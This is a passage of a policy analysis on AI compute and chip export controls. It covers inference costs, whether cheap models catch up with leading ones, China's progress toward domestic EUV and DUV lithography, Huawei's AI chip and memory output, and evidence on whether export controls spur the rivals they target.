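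Developers can also shift some of the compute a capability needs from training to use. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Ho and a colleague estimate that this improved early reasoning models' results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. But the newer Qwen model in the comparison above costs more to use than the one it outperformed, because it writes far more text for each answer.

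MIRI regards this cost as minor for misuse, and cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. That is persuasive for a criminal who needs one exploit, but a shortage of chips still limits somebody who wants to attack thousands of targets at once or whose task takes a model weeks of work. This limit loosens with time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the price of running open-weight models at a given score on a science test falls about 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

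### Whether cheap models catch up with the best

The access effect lets developers with small budgets reach a fixed capability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT, makes the stronger claim that cheap models will come close to the best models of their time. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises the paper in *AI* (2026).

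"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares two developers who both start with $1,000. The "meek" developer never spends more than that on a model. The other multiplies its budget by 3.6 every year and spends about $366 million after ten years. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but the gap between their models' errors later shrinks, even as the gap in spending keeps growing.

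The result follows from the scaling law for a model's error L, with a floor E that no amount of training removes:

L = E + A·C^(−α).

Here A is a constant and C is effective compute, meaning the operations used multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The gap between the meek model and the leading one is then

A·(C_meek^(−α) − C_lead^(−α)).

The leader's loss can't fall below the floor, so however much the leader spends, the gap can't exceed A·C_meek^(−α), the meek model's own distance from the floor. Better chips and algorithms shrink that distance every year.

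How soon this happens depends on how fast C_meek grows. The meek-models calculation assumes that better algorithms alone double effective compute about every eight months, for small and large budgets alike. But the same three researchers also worked on the study of transformers and LSTMs, which found that developers with small budgets gain far less from new algorithms than those with large ones. If that finding holds, convergence could come much later than the calculation suggests.

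The leaders' spending shows no sign that they expect rivals to catch up. In early 2025, after DeepSeek's results led many commentators to predict falling demand for chips, Epoch AI argued in an essay that efficiency raises spending. It reasoned that larger training runs become more attractive when a run of a given size produces a better model, and that cheaper AI services can replace more human work. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during the years when algorithms improved fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year.

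The growth in AI spending may not last. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of US economic output by 2000, then fell back as the market became saturated, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI expects AI spending to escape this pattern if AI learns to do most kinds of human work. But growth in spending doesn't refute the convergence claim, because the MIT calculation already assumes that the leader's budget grows 3.6-fold a year. The remaining dispute is whether a small difference in average error matters in practice.

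A small improvement in error sometimes clearly matters. It can bring a new capability, and in a contest the slightly better side may win nearly every time. The MIT researchers name adversarial settings as a possible exception to their result. Computer security is one such setting, so the result doesn't show that attackers with cheap models will match defenders with expensive ones. This dispute matters less for a fixed-capability target. If a group can train a model good enough to break into an unrepaired hospital network, it can break in however far ahead the best models are, unless somebody has used those models to repair the network first.

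## How long a newcomer needs to rebuild leading-edge chipmaking

A group that can't buy new chips can wait until better algorithms reduce the number it needs. A large state can also try to make its own. China is the main example, and it has to do this without EUV lithography machines, which Dutch export controls have kept out of the country since 2019. How long chip controls can delay the Chinese state depends partly on how long Chinese companies take to replace those machines.

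### The parts of an EUV machine

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so it can print much finer lines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, counts about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers in a machine weighing some 180 tonnes. ASML makes only around 15% of it in-house, so a newcomer that can't buy from ASML's suppliers has to reproduce most of their work as well.

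Lasers hit 50,000 tin droplets a second, each about 30 micrometres wide, and turn them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A laboratory can produce weak EUV light for a few hours, but a factory needs a strong source that runs for months. With a weak source, every exposure takes longer and the machine prints too few wafers to pay for itself. Debris from the tin also dirties the mirror that collects the light. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, ASML's demonstration machines had about 10 watts of usable light in 2007. Cymer, an American supplier that ASML later bought, reached 11 watts in 2012, and sources in the 250-watt class entered commercial production only in 2018 and 2019.

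The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which take months to manufacture and align. Even a good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so after ten mirrors less than 3% remains. Slightly worse mirrors therefore require a much stronger light source. Zeiss keeps its EUV work in a subsidiary that supplies only ASML, and ASML owns 24.9% of that subsidiary.

Moving platforms called stages carry the wafer and the mask, the plate that holds the circuit pattern. A chip has dozens of layers, and each must align almost exactly with the one below to avoid what engineers call overlay error. The stages must move quickly and stop precisely, in a vacuum, for years. If a prototype aligns a few wafers correctly, that is little evidence that it can align thousands.

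A newcomer must also copy materials and tools outside the machine itself. Two Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya, supply the blank plates for EUV masks, and a third, Lasertec, makes equipment to inspect them for defects. Photoresist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer, also comes largely from Japan. Chinese companies have barely begun research on EUV resists, and they supply less than 1% of their home market even for resists used with older DUV machines.

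Once all the parts exist, engineers have to make them work together in a factory. When a wafer comes out faulty, they must find out whether the cause was the lithography machine or one of hundreds of other steps. ASML learned to do this alongside TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the world's best chipmakers. A Chinese toolmaker has to learn alongside SMIC, which has less experience and fewer good wafers to spare for testing.

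### ASML's record

American researchers began forming images with this kind of light in 1981, for microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, considered using it to make chips in 1984. When he presented his first results in 1986, the audience seemed unwilling to believe them.

Industry took over in 1997, when Intel led the creation of a research consortium called EUV LLC. It aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and one of them printed the first EUV test chip in 2008. ASML shipped what it called a production system in 2013, but Samsung and TSMC did not sell products made with EUV until 2019, 13 years after the first prototypes shipped.

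ASML's record may make the task look easier than it is, because ASML is the company that succeeded. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, although both were experienced makers of lithography machines. ASML itself ran short of cash, and in 2012 its three largest customers committed $6 billion in exchange for shares to keep the work going. On the other hand, part of the delay came from a lack of urgency, because chipmakers found ways in the early 2000s to get finer patterns out of DUV machines. China can't buy EUV machines, so its government has a stronger reason to hurry.

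### What China has built

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to Jacobs's summary of the report, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a team that included former ASML engineers completed the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it has not made a working chip. The government aims to produce working chips in 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. These details come from anonymous sources because the laboratory is secret.

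The team took parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, including some from Nikon and Canon equipment. These parts let it experiment before Chinese suppliers are ready, but salvage can't equip a production line. Optics remain a weak point. A research institute in Changchun got EUV light through a working optical system in early 2025, but its mirrors are still well behind Zeiss's in accuracy and consistency.

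In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a company founded two years earlier by former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai. The company claims an output above 15 watts, more than 100 hours of continuous running and 90% domestic components, and expects to bring the source to market in three to five years. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and the machine on display was switched off.

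Langdao Silex's 15-watt light source appears to put it where ASML was in about 2012, but it is probably further behind. ASML measures power where the light enters the rest of the optics, after the collecting mirror. According to Tom's Hardware, Langdao Silex probably measured it at the plasma, before any light was lost at that mirror. ASML and Cymer took about six years to get from 11 watts to between 125 and 150, which was still too little for volume production. Even at this power, Langdao Silex's source could help Chinese companies develop photoresists and inspect masks.

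Immersion DUV machines are much closer to use. They hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has begun producing them. It has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to send the first to the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

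ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026), and its current model exposes more than 310 wafers an hour. The Chinese machines' speed and overlay accuracy are unknown, and some key components still come from Japan. ASML plans to expand its capacity for immersion machines by 30% in 2027, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. That increase would be nearly twice China's planned output for the year.

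Lithography is well behind the rest of China's equipment industry. Chinese chipmakers already buy many domestic tools for etching and depositing thin films, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) describes domestic lithography as stuck at five machines a year.

### Comparing the forecasts

The most detailed public forecast is AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026). It estimates when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use, which is much harder to achieve than building one that works. It measures how long ASML or the whole industry took to get from one stage of development to a later one, then adds that time to the date of a comparable starting point in China.

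| Goal | Starting point in China | Time the same distance took elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV good enough for 7 nm chips | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 30 years, from the first DUV research tool to TSMC's 7 nm production | 2032 |
| | SMEE's first simple DUV machine, 2011 | 27 years, from ASML's first such machine to TSMC's 7 nm production | 2038 |
| | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025, matched to ASML in 2007 | 8 to 11 years | 2033–2036 |
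| EUV good enough for 5 nm chips | A national industrial plan, 2015 | 23 years, from EUV LLC to TSMC's 5 nm production | 2038 |
| | Huawei's entry, about 2021 | 23 years | 2044 |
| | The Shenzhen prototype, 2025, matched to ASML in 2006–2008 | 12 to 14 years | 2037–2039 |

Names such as "7 nm" (nanometres) refer to generations of chip technology, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. The results for each goal are close together, but this is weak confirmation because every row relies on the same industrial history. Matching the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's early machine is also partly guesswork, because ASML's machine had printed a test chip by 2008, whereas the Shenzhen prototype has printed none and depends on foreign parts.

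The AI Futures Project treats these dates as a starting point and lists reasons China could get there sooner. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried making its plasma from xenon before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. Former ASML employees bring unwritten knowledge, and Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times. A state fund plans to spend $48 billion on the chip industry, including lithography. AI may also speed up the work, especially the software and simulations, although experiments with materials will still take time.

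There are also reasons to expect later dates. Chinese chipmakers have long avoided domestic lithography machines because a bad machine ruins expensive wafers. SMEE built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 and has sold almost none since. SMEE's suppliers have far less commercial experience than Zeiss or Trumpf, which makes ASML's lasers. A delay in any essential component holds up the whole machine.

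In September 2026, analysts at the bank UBS reached a similar conclusion about EUV by studying patents on light sources and lasers. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that they found China at roughly the point ASML had reached in 2004. If China took as long as ASML did from there, volume production would begin around 2041. The analysts expect no viable Chinese alternative within ten years. Their agreement with the prototype reports is more informative because the patents are independent evidence. But a secret project may not file patents, and the study left out mirrors and stages.

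Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that Korean experts also doubt China can build a viable machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suggests that China announces prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are useless. He notes that a small Korean company could also truthfully claim to have printed a pattern with its own EUV source, without being any closer to commercial chipmaking.

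ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China, and predicted in March 2026 that it would have entirely domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His EUV forecast conflicts with the others less than it seems to, because ASML's own machines could have been called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019. The same is true of the Shenzhen insiders' estimate, because a first working chip in 2030 could be followed by volume production in the late 2030s.

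The forecasters disagree more about immersion DUV. UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of these machines in two to five years, between 2028 and 2031, while the AI Futures Project's dates centre on 2035. The AI Futures Project's forecast is for machines capable of commercial 7 nm production, which need much better overlay than machines for 28 nm chips. The project already knew that Yuliangsheng aimed to mass-produce a machine in 2027, but it expects that machine to make 28 nm chips. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) treated the start of production in July as undermining the project's forecast, which was barely a month old. Both forecasts could be right if China makes many 28 nm machines around 2030 and 7 nm machines a few years later.

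The July news should still move the 7 nm date somewhat earlier. The AI Futures Project says the best sign of progress would be chipmakers putting domestic machines into their factories, and SMIC is due to receive some in 2026. A group of Chinese academics and industry executives has proposed a 2030 target for a trial 7 nm production line that uses only domestic equipment, which would be consistent with large-scale use in the early 2030s. For EUV, no evidence so far justifies expecting volume production before the second half of the 2030s.

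### Making advanced chips with older machines

SMIC already makes 7 nm chips without EUV, using immersion DUV machines from ASML. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and it can still buy some immersion models. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to stop those sales.

An immersion DUV machine can print features for 28 nm chips in one exposure. For finer patterns, engineers split a layer's design among several masks and print them one after another, a method called multi-patterning. VerWey reports ASML's estimate that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV. A factory using DUV therefore needs more machines, masks and photoresist to make the same number of chips.

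Each extra step is also another chance to ruin the chip. Suppose, for illustration, that every lithography step spoils 1% of the chips. After nine steps, 91% would survive (0.99⁹), but after 34 steps only 71% would (0.99³⁴). In practice, alignment between patterns, called overlay, makes the problem worse, because the partial patterns have to line up with each other within a layer as well as with the layers below.

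Large chips suffer most. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of working chips, called the yield, is roughly

Y = e^(−D·A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With an invented value of 0.2 for D, a chip of 6.65 square centimetres has a yield of 26%, and one of 4 square centimetres has a yield of 45%. These are approximately the sizes of the processor dies, the separate pieces of silicon, in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 AI chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for this reason, since many of the older ones came from TSMC and the new ones depend much more on SMIC.

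Extra manufacturing steps can't close the gap in density. SMIC's best process in mass production puts 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. SMIC's next process adds only about 20%. Phones give a rough idea of what the gap means in practice. According to SemiAnalysis, the Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip made in China when it appeared in late 2025, performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship phone (reported in Lee 2026, *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

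### Memory and Huawei's output

Better lithography would not immediately give Huawei many more AI chips, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before the US controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026. Half of them use slower memory in place of HBM, so they are suited mainly to the part of inference in which a model reads the user's input. Around 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use HBM made in China.

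Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, each several times more powerful than Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will match the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's will match that of 23 million. Huawei will therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and at most 6% at the upper end of the estimate's range.

With Chinese HBM alone, the gap would be far larger. It is the product of how much usable memory each company has and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

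| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73-fold | 2.7-fold | about 200-fold |
| 2028 | 11-fold | 9-fold | about 100-fold |

Memory should become less of an obstacle as CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects the company to start 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But Nvidia's chips will improve too, so by 2028 Huawei's weaker processors will account for nearly as much of the gap as its lack of memory. Fixing the memory shortage alone will therefore help less than it first appears.

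Neither smuggling nor a very rapid expansion of Chinese memory production would bring Huawei close to Nvidia's output. If Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM from smugglers in 2028 as from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia. With the rapid expansion in memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030 on optimistic assumptions, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

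Huawei's own plans don't show it catching up. The company intends to double the performance of its chips with each generation up to the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Since SMIC's processes will improve so little, most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package, and both raise the risk of defects. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits on top of each other, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

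Connecting many weak chips can partly make up for the weakness of each one. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's current racks join 72. But data has to travel further in such a large system, and chips sit idle while they wait for it. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete the run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

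Huawei's output compares better with Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth instead of computing power, at about 3.2% in 2028 using only domestic HBM. That measure suits some kinds of inference, where chips spend much of their time reading the model's weights from memory. Huawei may therefore be better able to run models for many users than to train new ones.

### First chip, volume production and parity

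A first working chip shows that a machine's parts work together, but volume production also requires the machine to run reliably at a cost customers will pay. ASML took 11 years to get from one to the other. Matching the leaders takes even longer, because they keep improving. If China began producing 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines in 2040, it would match what TSMC could do in 2020. It would also have to build many machines, since ASML has already shipped hundreds.

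If the aim is to keep China from leading at the frontier, the date that matters is when it reaches parity, and on present evidence chip controls could serve that aim well into the 2030s. They are much less effective at keeping a state from reaching a fixed capability. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to 44 clusters of 20,000 H100s, and still to five if only the chips with Chinese HBM are counted. A government that needed chips badly enough could also subsidise a factory with poor yields, so forecasts of commercial production may overstate how long it would have to wait.

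Countries that can buy ASML's machines have an easier task. The Japanese company Rapidus, founded in 2022 with government support, licensed chip technology from IBM, bought EUV equipment from ASML, and aims to make 2 nm chips in volume in 2027. It still has to achieve good yields and win customers from TSMC, and either could take years longer than planned. If Rapidus succeeds, it would add another maker of leading-edge chips, but it would depend on ASML just as TSMC does, so the lithography chokepoint would remain.

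## Whether export controls speed up the rivals they are meant to delay

Forecasts of Chinese chipmaking depend on how hard China tries, and critics of export controls argue that the controls make it try harder. Before a ban, a Chinese foundry buys foreign machines because they are better, and Chinese toolmakers sell almost nothing. A ban forces the foundry to buy domestic machines. The toolmaker then gets revenue and learns what goes wrong in a real factory, which it needs to know to build a better machine. Eventually the foundry no longer needs the foreign supplier.

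Defenders of the controls reply that money buys little without the tools and know-how, and that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Blablová and Rahman (2025) point out in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that China's first state chip fund dates from 2014 and that its 2017 AI plan already named hardware as a weak point.

Even if controls bring forward the date of self-sufficiency, an effect called the spur below, the rival doesn't get chips sooner than if it had been free to buy them. The disadvantage comes later, when the rival no longer needs imports and controls can't restrict it. Hypothetically, suppose a country would make its own advanced chips by 2040 under free trade, but by 2036 if controls began in 2022. The controls would restrict it for 14 years. But if a dangerous capability first appeared in 2037, they could no longer delay it, while a government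 that had waited could still cut off new supplies for three years. Waiting also has a disadvantage, because by then the country would own a large stock of imported chips.

### Restrictions and responses since 2018

The first Trump administration mostly targeted individual companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The administration put them on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive controlled goods. Since October 2022, US rules have also restricted exports of whole classes of chips and tools to all of China.

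| Period | US and allied restrictions | Chinese measures in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | The US lists the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, then Huawei. The Netherlands stops EUV exports to China. | A second state chip fund, of about $29 billion |
| 2020 | The US stops foreign foundries that use American technology from supplying Huawei, and lists SMIC. | Tax exemptions of up to ten years for advanced chip factories |
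| 2022 | The US restricts advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. | A complaint to the World Trade Organization |
| 2023 | Japan restricts 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands the best DUV machines. The US tightens its chip limits. | A ban on the US company Micron's memory chips in critical infrastructure, and export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
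| 2024 | The Netherlands extends its licensing to more DUV machines. The US restricts HBM. | A third state fund, of about $48 billion, and a ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US |
| 2025 | The US blocks Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market, then allows it again. In December it agrees to sell the stronger H200. | Pressure on companies not to buy the H20, and a quota for domestic equipment |
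| 2026 | The US licenses H200 sales in January, then restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies in November. | Limits on H200 imports, and a promise of countermeasures |

The later state funds in the table continued a policy that began in 2014, so not every Chinese measure is a reaction to export controls. The equipment quota became public in December 2025, when Reuters reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment in new capacity.

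The H200 rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use. The chips also had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing held back most of the chips. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The day before the announcement, the US Commerce Department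 had issued new rules on chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia 'no longer' shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*.

The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would write tool controls into law. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China. Five named Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, could get equipment, spare parts or repairs only in exceptional cases. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before Washington extended its own to their companies. More recent accounts say eight months. Dutch and Japanese companies may still service machines in Chinese factories where American companies may not, a gap that ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* considers major.

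In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The first would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, and the second would require exported chips to have location tracking or a similar safeguard. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that negotiators had also softened the ban on servicing to a licence requirement. The Dutch government opposes the bill, and its trade minister told parliament that the restrictions go "far, far too far", according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

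### What happened to companies under controls

The best evidence that export controls spur innovation in the country they target comes from a 2007 US rule restricting exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

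The affected firms' imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from the world as a whole, so other countries did not make up for the lost US supply. Relative to the comparison firms, their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded by filing 361% more patent applications related to those goods. This increase was from a low base, since the likelihood that a supplier applied for any such patent in a given year rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

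The comparison is good but imperfect. Officials chose which products to drop partly by checking whether other countries sold them, so the dropped products were probably already easier to replace. China also launched a national programme for home-grown technology in 2006, which included chipmaking equipment. The study's main comparison accounts for policies that differ between counties, but not for a national policy that favours particular products, so some of the extra research might have happened without the American rule. Patents also don't show that firms can build machines that work in a factory.

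Studies disagree about how the Entity List affects innovation by the firms on it. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, World Bank, 2024) compared 182 Chinese firms on the list with similar firms that were not, and found that being on it reduced both the number and the quality of their patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched firms over 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in R&D. But *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that both patents and R&D rose among companies traded on China's stock exchanges. Publicly traded companies can raise money to replace what they lose, which may explain part of the difference. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that being put on the Entity List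 also reduced firms' revenue, employment and assets.

The findings on suppliers are more consistent. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones. After the United States added a Chinese company to its export control list, the company's Chinese suppliers' shares gained 3.48% more than market movements would predict, while its American suppliers' shares lost 2.93%, according to *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*. Investors evidently expected orders to move to China. If controls do spur Chinese companies, the effect should therefore be strongest among those that sell tools and materials to SMIC, and less visible at SMIC or Huawei.

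Export controls may still do little to speed up a rival's industry as a whole. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields, but local applications did not change significantly.

### Market shares without the controls

The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese makers of chipmaking tools had less than a tenth of their home market in 2021 and have over a quarter in 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*). Some of this growth would probably have happened without export controls. Chinese technology was already becoming less dependent on foreign knowledge, and by 2025 Chinese patents drew on Chinese science more than on any other country's, according to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026).

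The timing nevertheless supports the critics. After seven years of state funding, domestic toolmakers still had less than a tenth of the market, because subsidies had not overcome chipmakers' reluctance to use unproven machines. The threat of losing foreign supplies gave chipmakers a reason to take the risk, and the domestic share grew much faster afterwards. The equipment quota now also pushes them to buy domestic machines, but Beijing might not have imposed it if foreign supplies had seemed secure.

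Chinese chipmakers also reacted by stockpiling. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and by one estimate its factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. CXMT and the memory maker YMTC have enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Stockpiled machines shorten the delay from a later ban, and they may fill factory space that would otherwise have gone to Chinese machines. Restrictions that come slowly and with plenty of warning therefore cause less delay, but also give China less reason to develop its own machines.

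Nvidia's losses in China are weaker evidence that export controls speed up its rivals than they appear. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2024, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that its share had dropped to zero and that US policy had "already largely backfired". Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026. But by then the United States had licensed the H200, and Beijing was limiting imports. Chinese officials had told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations, which conflicted with the US licences' requirement that the chips be used only inside China.

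It is hard to say whether Beijing would have kept Nvidia out if Washington had never restricted its sales. About a million Nvidia chips entered China legally in 2024, by the estimates that Blablová and Rahman cite, so the earlier controls probably did change Chinese policy. But Beijing did not reverse that policy when Washington relaxed the controls. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calls China's refusal of the weaker H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. Beijing's limits on the more powerful H200 make that less likely, although it may be holding out for Blackwell chips. If Beijing does intend to keep Nvidia out, relaxing the controls now would give China more computing power without much reducing its drive for self-sufficiency.

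Market share is also a poor measure of China's computing power. Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the whole of 2026 is about a ninth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter. The controls may do more to spur Chinese progress in software, which can improve without better lithography. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, an Nvidia chip designed to comply with US rules. DeepSeek then worked with Huawei's engineers on V4, released in April 2026, and optimised it for Huawei's Ascend chips. Other Chinese companies that want to run V4 now have a reason to buy Ascend chips and help improve the chips' software.

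### Controlling chips or the tools that make them

A ban on chips takes effect almost at once. McGuire estimates that three million H200s sold by Nvidia to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He assumes very high Chinese production of two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which makes that part of his estimate cautious. His assumption that China would accept three million H200s, five times as many as were waiting in Hong Kong, is doubtful.

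A two-to-three-year difference in computing power would delay a fixed capability by less than that. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to match 880,000 H100s. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so three million H200s would raise that year's supply about 4.4-fold. Under the earlier formula, withholding them would delay a fixed capability by ln(4.4)/ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which algorithms cut the compute requirement each year. The delay is about 16 months if g is 3 and eight months if g is 10. Both figures are too high because they ignore the chips China already has, and they apply only to a capability that would take most of China's new chips to reach.

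The boost from a chip ban goes mainly to Huawei, which can't easily turn extra orders into extra chips. It depends on SMIC, and US and allied controls on chipmaking tools limit what SMIC can make. Demand from Chinese cloud companies reportedly raised the price of Huawei's latest AI chip by about 20% in 2026, as happens when supply can't keep up. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's computing power. If SMIC could buy any machine it wanted, the same orders would pay for new factories. The boost from a chip ban therefore stays small only as long as the tool controls hold.

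Controls on chipmaking tools can last longer, but they work more slowly because the machines China already has keep running. The ban on EUV machines causes the most delay. It has probably encouraged the state's secret project in Shenzhen, but no Chinese company has an EUV machine to sell, so none can yet learn from paying customers.

Chinese companies are starting to produce immersion DUV machines. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, so a complete export ban would give these companies a large domestic market to sell to while they improve their machines. SMIC also uses immersion machines to make Huawei's AI chips, so the MATCH Act would eventually limit AI chip production too, but China's stockpile of machines would delay much of that effect.

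Restricting repairs could work faster. IO+ reports that yields in Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, well before Chinese machines could replace the installed ones. But a lithography expert who writes as Lithos Graphein warns that the abandoned machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, which could take them apart and hire ASML's local staff. Under the softened bill, the US government could avoid some of this by licensing repairs in factories that make ordinary chips but not in those that make AI processors.

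The number of countries that join a control also affects how much it spurs rivals. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report for a technology think tank that favors minimal controls, models a complete end to US chip sales to China. In its model, American firms lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Chinese firms gain only $9 billion of this, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms together gain $62 billion. If their governments joined the ban, China would lose more of its supply, but Chinese firms would also face less competition in the Chinese market.

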